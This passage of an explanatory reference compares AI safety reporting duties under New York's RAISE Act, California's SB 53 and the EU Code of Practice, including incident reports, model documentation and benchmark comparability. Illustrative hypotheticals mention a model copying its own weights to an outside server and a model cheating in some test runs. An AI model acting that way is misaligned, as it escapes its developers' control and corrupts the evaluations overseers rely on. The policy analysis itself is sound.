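- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
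- its significant owners
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries

A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more. A company with ten investors at 6% each would therefore name all ten if it were private and none if it were public.

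The statement has no items on the models themselves, such as their capabilities, tests or safeguards. Ownership can still matter to a regulator, for example if an investor from a hostile country acquires a large stake, and a working telephone number matters a great deal in an emergency.

The statement of a company's address and shareholders, filed with New York's office, is the only document for which either law explicitly lets an office prescribe the "form and the manner" of filing. The office can decide exactly how a company enters this information, and can fine it $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information goes uncorrected. Companies choose the layout of their public documents on catastrophic risk.

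The statement could still indirectly help readers of the other reports, because New York's office has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. Anyone could then check whether each listed company has published a framework and a transparency report. The list won't identify companies that should have filed but didn't. SB 53 doesn't require registration, so it produces no such list.

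### The official channels

New York opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, before its law took effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register there by January 1, 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, opened the portal and will also oversee incident reports. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the act and of other AI safety laws.

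The registration portal is behind a login (Bot Mutiny blog, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so outsiders can't see how its questions are laid out. The department has said the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect.

California has a single portal for two kinds of confidential report, critical safety incidents and internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to it from its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where it invites developers and members of the public to submit both. The page quotes the rule on quarterly summaries but has no sample form or guidance on what a good summary contains.

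Either portal could include fields that the statute doesn't mention, such as one for the model's name or a menu of incident types. A state could make its incident reports considerably more uniform just by designing the web page this way. This wouldn't affect the public documents, because developers post those on their own websites.

### Mandatory, standardized and objective?

New York's legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" by frontier developers are necessary. It took the phrase from California's law, changing "reporting" to "disclosures". This finding states a purpose, and the sections that follow only partly match it.

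The laws make disclosure mandatory and standardize its topics and timing. Before they passed, a company could release a model and say nothing about outside evaluators without breaking a rule. A large developer now has to address the subject each time it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies one.

The word "objective" is harder to defend, because no item requires a named test, a unit of measurement or a scale. Two people would be certain to record the same answers only for release dates, web addresses and shareholders, which reveal the least about danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more direct than the finding, writing in its analysis that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks.

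Leaving the format open was partly a political choice. The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and described how lawmakers had narrowed it to answer opponents by simplifying the disclosure requirements, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There was also a practical case for it, because if a legislature had written particular tests into the law in 2025, every new model might have passed them a year later.

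California's law encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", but expressly doesn't require them to. New York left that provision out. On November 18, 2026, California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

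### The 2025 version of the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The 2025 text covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate such a model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The replacement has neither cost test, and it covers a distilled model only if that model itself passes 10^26 operations.

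The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act had a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework, and state authorities could obtain unredacted copies of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Jones Walker noted that the earlier text also had a broader list of reportable incidents, which included unauthorized use of a frontier model.

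Hochul objected that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version, from 2025, required an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualified and a plain statement of what happened. The amendment made the form of the report more specific only by adding a yes/no question about internal use.

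## How does the EU Code of Practice divide reporting between a form and a written report?

Unlike the California and New York laws, the EU Code includes a form. In this Model Documentation Form, a company records a model's size, the data and computation that went into it, and how people can get access to it. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also write a separate Safety and Security Model Report, in which they explain in prose why the model's risks are acceptable.

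Companies send the Model Report to the AI Office when they release a model, but they keep the form in their own files until officials request parts of it. Officials therefore don't automatically receive the data that would go most easily into a spreadsheet.

### The Model Documentation Form

The *Model Documentation Form* has 36 labelled items, from the company's legal name to the energy used to train the model.

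| Subject | Item | Form of the answer | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release date | Date | AI Office, national authorities, businesses building on the model |
| Properties | Types of input | Tick boxes, with a space for others | All three |
| Properties | Number of parameters (weights) | Number for the AI Office, size band for the others | All three |
| Licensing | Link to the licence | Link, or a statement that none exists | AI Office, national authorities |
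| Use | Intended uses | About 200 words | All three |
| Use | Required hardware | About 100 words | Businesses only |
| Training | Reasons for key design choices | About 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data | Where the data came from | Tick boxes | All three |
| Computation | Training compute | Number, more precise for the AI Office | AI Office, national authorities |
| Energy | Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | AI Office, national authorities |

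Fifteen items on the form are written answers with a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Most of the other items take a date, a number, a link, a short list or a tick.

Unlike either state law, the form has a field for training compute. The company enters the number to at least two significant figures. While the EU has no official counting method, the company also describes the method it used, so a reader could at least tell whether two companies counted differently.

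Similarly, a company can enter "N/A" in the energy field if its chip or cloud supplier has not provided the information it needs, but it then has to disclose what kind of information is missing. The field for the computation a model uses when answering is looser, because the company picks the task and the hardware for the measurement. One company might measure the generation of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), and another might choose a different task.

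Three columns of crosses on the form show whether the AI Office, national authorities and businesses building on the model can receive each answer. Some items have a precise version for the AI Office and a vaguer one for other recipients. The imaginary training run from the start of this reference used 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The AI Office could obtain that figure, a national authority could obtain only "10^26", and a business building on the model would get nothing. If the model had 600 billion parameters, the AI Office could see the exact number, while the other two would see only the band from 500 billion to 1 trillion.

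National authorities likewise can learn only whether training took less than a month, one to three months, three to six months, or longer. The AI Office can get the number of days and of "hardware days", the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran. The imaginary company's 50,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 4.5 million hardware days. An official who knew the chips' speed could use this to roughly check the compute figure, though the form has no field for how fully the company used the chips.

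Only the AI Office can request information from the forms, either on its own initiative or for a national authority, and it must state the legal basis and purpose. It can request only the items strictly necessary for the task at hand, which would make it hard to gather every company's answers just to build a comparison table. Any information officials receive is confidential.

Companies are supposed to give businesses the parts of the form meant for them without being asked, but in practice a business may still have to ask. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI directs customers to a web form for requesting "relevant EU AI Act model documentation". A business that doesn't get what it is entitled to can use a European Commission complaints channel.

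The form has no items on dangerous capabilities or safety tests. The closest items are two written answers on how the company screened its training data for unsuitable sources, such as illegal content, and for bias. The transparency chapter published by the European Commission (2025) leaves the extra documentation on models with systemic risk to the Code's safety chapter.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

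The chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divides the Model Report into five parts. All five consist almost entirely of prescribed headings, but many of the headings are much narrower than those in the state laws.

**Model description and behaviour.** The company describes the model's architecture, abilities and training, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also describes how people use the model, including any role in building or overseeing other AI models. It must specify the principles it intends the model to follow, which of them take priority, and the topics on which the model should refuse. It must also supply the exact text of the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Requiring the exact text leaves the company less room to paraphrase the prompt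 flatteringly.

**Reasons for proceeding.** The company gives a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and explains how it decided to go ahead. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Suppose a company argues that its model's risks are acceptable because the model can't search specialist biology databases. The company would have to list access to such a database as one of these conditions, and revise the report if it later gave the model that access.

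The longest part covers **risk identification, analysis and mitigation**. The company must report all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how it ran and scored the tests, and, where applicable, how the model compares with humans. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and the resources testers had. Finally, it must outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months, the same period that BIS chose for planned training runs.

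For each relevant test, the company attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random sampling prevents the company from choosing the best ones, but five samples can easily miss rare behavior. If a model cheated in 2% of its test runs, five samples would have a 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, chance of including a case of cheating. A 95% chance would take about 150 samples. The AI Office can request more samples, and the company has to add any other run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

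The company also has to estimate how likely each systemic risk is and how severe the harm would be. The Code allows "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" estimates, though it could have made this a fixed field. One company could call a risk "moderate" while another gives it a 1–2% chance of causing €1 billion to €5 billion in damage.

**External reports.** The company includes or links to any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company has to justify the lack of outside testing under the Code's exemptions.

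In the part on **changes to the risk landscape**, the company reports anything about the model that materially changes the risks companies and regulators have to manage. The examples include a new way to improve models' abilities and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. This part is nearly a catch-all question, but it covers only changes that are relevant to how companies assess and reduce systemic risk.

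### How much detail, and how often?

The Code sets no length for a Model Report, so a company has no suggested word count for explaining why its model is safe enough to release, though it has one for describing the model's architecture on the form. The Code requires, for example, a "high-level description" of the architecture and a "detailed justification" for the decision to proceed. The level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies may include less.

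Companies must also keep other documents for at least ten years after the model's release in case the AI Office requests them. These include detailed descriptions of the architecture, the tests and the safeguards.

A company should send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The interim version must give the company's reasons for proceeding and describe the changes to the risk landscape. For a model released on Monday, February 1, 2027, the full report could arrive as late as February 22, three weeks after release.

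After release, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable could do this. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it has to finish updating the report before offering the changed version. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so, and then five business days to send the confirmed update to the AI Office.

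The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The update for the February model is due by August 1. The company can skip it if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the company's range within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

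Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Officials can therefore follow a company's reasoning from one version to the next. This is harder with the state frameworks because developers may take old versions offline.

### What must companies publish?

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

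Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the first decision falls to the company. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". California, by contrast, requires a public transparency report with every new frontier model.

The same condition applies to a company's safety framework, which the AI Office also receives in full. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

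As in the states, a company's own definitions shape what it reports. The Code requires "measurable" risk tiers for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own tiers. OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and what counts as substantial is largely a matter of judgement. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and publishes no numbered tiers. The full version sent to the AI Office may contain more.

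### The serious-incident report

The Code's incident report has nine items, compared with four in California and New York:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximation
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. the material available on the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
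8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed
9. any related patterns from monitoring the model after release, such as near misses

The dates and the model's name are fixed fields, and the other items are prescribed headings. The list includes two of the items missing from the state reports, the model's name and the number of people hurt. A company that doesn't yet have some of the information must note that in the report, so officials can tell whether a cause is unknown or was left out.

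The first seven items go into an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

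A company has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even if it isn't certain. Companies have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. The Code doesn't explain why, but it may be because a breach can spread while officials wait.

Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server on March 1 and the company finds out on March 8. The Code requires the initial report by March 13, even if nobody was hurt. Under the two state laws, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

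Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company's own actions determine when the 60 days begin.

The list, like the state reports, has no item for the date that starts the deadline. Official counts could also be misleading, because a company may combine several similar incidents in one report if they occur close together.

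### Why did the drafters drop performance indicators?

During drafting, the Code might have included a third kind of reporting item, key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure how well a company is keeping a commitment. One such KPI might have been the share of new models for which a company finished its safety tests before release. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for KPIs in codes of practice where appropriate.

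The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no KPIs. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. They gave no reason in the two sentences announcing this, and they did not attribute the change to any group that responded to their survey on the second draft, which drew 336 responses.

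The best clue is one of the drafting principles in the same document, that measures should be hard to circumvent, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for what matters. If the Code had counted hours of red-team testing, a company could have improved its score by paying for 1,000 hours of undemanding work. Someone reading a description of the tests would be more likely to notice.

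Two other principles support the same conclusion. The chairs wanted the code to keep up with the technology and to recognise companies that found better or less burdensome ways to make models safe. A fixed indicator could penalise such a company. For example, if a company replaced 500 hours of manual testing with an automated method that found more problems, the manual testing hours it reported would fall to zero.

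The safety chapter was meant for roughly 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement by its chairs on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Officials can read that many reports, and an average across so few companies would be of little use.

The case for indicators is also good, and parts of it appear in the same draft. The chairs wanted measures specific enough for companies to understand clearly how to meet them. They also wanted the AI Office to be able to see trends and monitor whether the Code was working. Indicators would have helped with both. If the share of models tested before release fell from 95% to 70% in a year, officials would see the drop at once from an indicator, but they would have to work it out from written reports.

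The drafters' choice of prose makes most sense for judgements about whether a model is safe, where a bad number could be worse than none. It makes less sense for routine facts, such as whether a company finished its tests before release, which are hard to misreport without lying. The Code could have used indicators for those facts and kept prose for the rest.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions that companies largely set themselves and that are hard to compare. Indicators might have addressed this problem, but it remains. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as when a company decides to stop testing. It would require companies to disclose these choices without dictating them.

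### Templates and filing since 2025

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for one of the written reports, a serious incident template with fields that follow the Code's list (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

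The template may still lack a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The law firm act legal remarked in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the template to show this clearly. A separate template for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has tick boxes for it. That template also has date fields in a set format for when the company detected the incident and when it realised it had to report it.

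The Commission doesn't appear to have published a similar template for the Model Report. The closest thing is a detailed checklist in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Commission's study of how companies should assign responsibility for systemic risk. Companies have to describe how they assign this responsibility in their frameworks, so the checklist may make that part more similar from one company to another.

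Companies can submit a Model Report to the AI Office through a public link or a secure channel that the office specifies. The full reports are confidential unless a company publishes them, so outsiders can't tell how long they are or how closely they follow the Code's headings.

The AI Office also asks providers its own questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess risks and report incidents. These requests give the EU some of the flexibility that BIS wanted, in addition to its published form and list of headings.

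Not every large developer has agreed to use these documents. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter, so xAI has committed to writing Model Reports but not to filling in the Model Documentation Form.

Meta's refusal to sign covers the safety chapter too. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed either as of early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the safety chapter as optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and the list of signatories doesn't show which of the smaller ones accepted it.

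## Can reports from different developers be compared?

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release similar models on the same day. Both have more than $500 million in revenue, used more than 10^26 operations to train their models, do business in California and New York, and have signed the EU Code. A reader who wants to know which model is riskier looks for eight facts.

The table shows what kind of item each rule has for them. BIS never published its questions under the Commerce proposal, so that column shows only which topics the questions had to cover.

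| Fact | Commerce proposal | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Listed topic | Nothing | Fixed field |
| Release date | Nothing | Fixed field | Fixed field |
| Biological-risk test result | Listed topic | Prescribed heading | Prescribed heading |
| Testers' access to the model | Nothing | Nothing | Prescribed heading |
| Security of the weights | Listed topic | Prescribed heading | Prescribed heading |
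| Third-party evaluation | Nothing | Prescribed heading | Prescribed heading |
| Risk from internal use | Catch-all only | Prescribed heading | Prescribed heading, in part |
| Known limitations | Catch-all only | Nothing | Prescribed heading, in part |

"In part" means that the EU's Model Report covers only some of the subject, such as a model's role in building other AI models or the limits of its safeguards.

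The only fixed field in the state laws' column is the release date, which is the same for Alder and Birch. If Alder used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Birch used 4 × 10^26, only the AI Office could find that out, unless the companies chose to publish the figures.

Because the headings are prescribed, both reports will include something on most of the other facts, but they may share few details. Alder might describe the security of its weights by naming the outside standard it follows and giving the number of employees who can copy them. Birch might write that it uses "layered, industry-leading controls". Alder's answer is more informative, but Birch's weights could still be more secure.

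Two equally capable models can have very different reported scores on the same biological-risk test, even though this result seems the easiest to compare because many tests already produce a number. For example, both companies could run the same virology test, with Alder reporting 30% and Birch 97%, which would make Birch's model look far more dangerous.

### How test conditions change a score

If a model has a 30% chance of answering any question on the test correctly in one attempt, a company could honestly report any of the five scores below for it. The figures for worked examples and the search tool are invented, and the other changes follow from arithmetic.

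| Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 30% |
| Safeguards on, so the model refuses half the questions | 15% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 40% |
| A tool for searching scientific papers | 50% |
| Ten attempts, with credit if any answer is right | 97% |

The last score is 100% minus the chance of failing all ten attempts, which is 0.7^10, or about 3%. This assumes the attempts are independent. Real models often fail the same question repeatedly, so ten attempts would usually raise the score by less than this.

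Which score is appropriate depends on who is using the model and for what. Allowing ten attempts is fair if the user can recognise a right answer, as a programmer can by running the code, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one works. The 15% score might describe what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but it would badly understate what someone could get after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

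Something similar happened with a real test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which asks models to troubleshoot problems in laboratory work. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, where the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

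The second version is harder partly because guessing is less useful. With five options and one right answer, a guesser is right 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be right, there are 31 possible answers, and a guess is right about 3% of the time. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI's report stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But on a form with a box for the "virology test score", OpenAI could have entered either 59% or 44% for o3, and 59% would have shown no progress since o1.

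Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biological and chemical test results only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison wasn't quite like for like, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

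The o3 example is a good objection to the argument that fixed fields make two companies' numbers comparable. Numbers reported in the same format can hide differences in method, and readers may trust them more than a vague sentence because they look exact. The usual solution is to add fields for the method. The *Model Documentation Form* does this for training compute, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, does it for biological and chemical tests, with entries for prompts, tools and sampling.

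With extra fields, a reader could see that Alder allowed one attempt and Birch allowed ten, but not what Birch would have scored with one. To make that known, the companies would have to run the test in the same way or give someone else enough access to do it for them.

### Do written reports solve the problem?

A written report has room for all of these conditions, which is the main argument for using narrative to report test results, but companies may leave them out. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM standard. For most tests, two analysts worked separately and then settled their differences in a group. The team sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

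Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19.

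The three companies also left out different things. All of them used a version of the virology test, but Google DeepMind gave the margin of error and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no margin of error. Each report might seem complete on its own. Three researchers found the gaps by checking the reports against a list of what should be there, and most readers don't have such a list or the time to use it.

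The sample is small and predates both the standard and the state laws, so it can't show what reports look like now. Reed and colleagues also chose comparatively detailed reports. Some other companies had published too little about these tests for the exercise to be worthwhile.

### What happens when outsiders supply the form?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company on the same 100 questions to try to make their narrative disclosures comparable. Each question has a definition and an example of an answer that would earn a point. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on matters ranging from training data to their models' effects on the economy. The work took the team a year.

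The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and how people used their models after release. Most published risk and capability tests, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

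The previous edition provides good evidence that specific questions produce more information. In 2023, the index team relied on what companies had already made public, and the average score was 37. In 2024, it asked companies to submit reports against the 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. Companies voluntarily disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used. These facts would presumably have stayed private if the team had asked only for a general description of each model.

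The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had also added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and changed many of the indicators to keep up with the industry. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive. Any official form would have the same problem whenever its fields changed.

Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported using 6.00 × 10^23 operations to train its model and estimated the energy used. In 2025 it reported neither, even though it had one of the three highest scores.

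The effort a company puts into its submission also affects its score. Seven companies wrote their own submissions and the index team wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The three highest scorers all wrote their own. A low score may partly reflect a company's reluctance to spend staff time on the index, although a company that wanted to be open would probably have found the time.

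### Why do the scorings disagree?

Another study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), rated xAI at about 80%. Its system searches for public documents on a model, asks three language models whether each topic appears in detail, in passing or not at all, and uses the majority answer. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index and 80% in the Atlas, probably more because the two studies weight topics differently than because they differ on what xAI had published. In the Stanford index, 34 of the 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computation. In the Atlas, safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score, while hardware, software and energy together make up 5%. The studies also looked at different models, with the index scoring Grok 3 and the Atlas team's review of frontier documentation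 covering the later Grok 4.1.

The low cost of the Atlas raises a larger objection to fixed fields. If software can read every system card and fill in a table, a government may not need to make companies fill in forms. The objection is a good one for facts that are already in the text, because a language model can find a release date on page 140 as easily as on page 1. But it can't extract a number of attempts that the company never wrote down, and it can mistake a passing remark for an answer. Wan and colleagues also used AI agents to look for information and found them helpful, but still reviewed every item by hand.

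The Atlas also shows how little structure these documents share. In a sample of documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, evaluation information under 52, and licence information under eight. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes the same problem in system cards, whose sections, metrics and risk categories differ from company to company.

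Shared headings alone wouldn't make reports comparable. Model cards were proposed as a template in 2019, and a 2024 study of 32,111 of them by Liang and colleagues found that developers filled them in unevenly. The Atlas found the same pattern in its 100 cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings. Many of the cards that mentioned safety gave little detail. Most of these models are much smaller than the ones the frontier laws cover, but with any template that nobody enforces, developers could plausibly fill in the parts they already know and skip the parts that would take extra work.

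### Comparing promises

Safety frameworks are harder to compare than system cards because they consist mainly of commitments, and the strength of a commitment depends on small differences in wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with supporting quotations and reasons.

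Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

Reducing text to a yes/no field can make the comparison worse. Suppose Alder promises to pause development if a model crosses its danger threshold, and Birch says it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate". A table that recorded only whether each company had a pause policy would show a tick for both, although Birch has promised almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like Birch's in most of the frameworks.

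Their scores still depend on judgement, and they assess whether a commitment exists more than how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The published quotations partly make up for this, because a reader who thinks Anthropic deserved a lower score on some criterion can look up the sentence the score was based on.

Anthropic's 34% here and its roughly 80% in the Atlas are compatible, because this study scored promises about managing risk and the Atlas scored documentation of models. Putting both numbers in a single "transparency" column would be the same mistake as comparing a result from one attempt with a result from ten.

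### Standard tags in company accounts

Financial regulators have worked on this problem for much longer. Each year, a US public company files a report called a 10-K, which combines financial statements with long written sections on the business and its risks. Companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in a format called XBRL. The label for net income, for example, is the same whatever the company calls it on the page, so software can collect the figure from thousands of filings without interpreting each layout.

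Blankespoor (2016) found that companies put more numbers in their reports after XBRL arrived. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) take this as a sign that companies supply more quantitative information when readers can process it more easily. The finding is about how much companies disclose, so it doesn't show that their figures became more comparable. It does suggest that a format can change what companies write, as well as how easily people read it.

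Standard labels only work if companies use the same ones. XBRL lets a company create a custom tag when it thinks no standard tag fits. Suppose one software company reports $2 billion under the standard tag for revenue, and a rival creates a tag for "subscription and platform revenue, net of credits" and reports $2 billion there. A program that collects the standard tag will find the first figure and miss the second. The rival may have a good reason, since its figure might measure something different. But someone has to read the definition of each custom tag before using the number, just as they would with ordinary text.

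The EU's form has a small version of the same problem. It provides tick boxes for types of output and a space for anything not listed. One developer might tick "images" for a model that produces three-dimensional designs, while another writes "3D objects" in the space. Officials then have to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. A regulator can reduce this problem by regularly reading the "other" answers and adding common ones to the list.

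### More words, less information

The written parts of annual reports have a worse record. Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, while the typical report became less specific in its wording and had fewer informative numbers for its length.

They counted three kinds of unhelpful text:

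- **Redundant text** repeats a whole sentence from elsewhere in the same report. The median rose from about 800 words to almost 3,300.
- **Boilerplate** is a sentence containing a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies. It roughly tripled.
- **Sticky text** is a sentence containing an eight-word phrase from the same company's report the year before. It also roughly tripled.

Most of the growth in length came from new disclosure rules. Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the text into 150 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all of the increase: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. The amount of text on each jumped in the year a new requirement took effect. Companies to which a requirement was probably less relevant often wrote about it anyway, and their text was especially high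 in boilerplate.

The risk factors section is a prescribed heading, like those in the state AI laws. A company that has little to disclose, or wants to disclose little, can fill such a section with sentences that would apply equally well to its competitors. If AI developers do the same, their frameworks will look more alike but become less useful to compare. For example, if two companies both write that they "employ rigorous evaluations throughout the model lifecycle," readers can't tell from that sentence whether their evaluations are similar.

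AI reporting could turn out differently, because a handful of companies will file these reports, instead of thousands, and officials can read each one closely. At present, the differences between these companies' documents are a bigger problem than the similarities. The measure of boilerplate is also imperfect. It counts common phrases, some of which are common because they describe something accurately. Dyer and colleagues describe trends in the text and don't claim that readers would have been better off without the new disclosures.

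### Comparing a company with its own past

Reusing text from year to year has an advantage. If a company copies most of its previous report, it probably had a reason for changing the sentences that differ.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested this on the quarterly and annual reports of US companies. It compared each report with the company's earlier ones and sorted companies by how much the text had changed. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and bought shares in those that didn't would have earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than standard models of risk and return predict. Changes in the annual reports also predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies.

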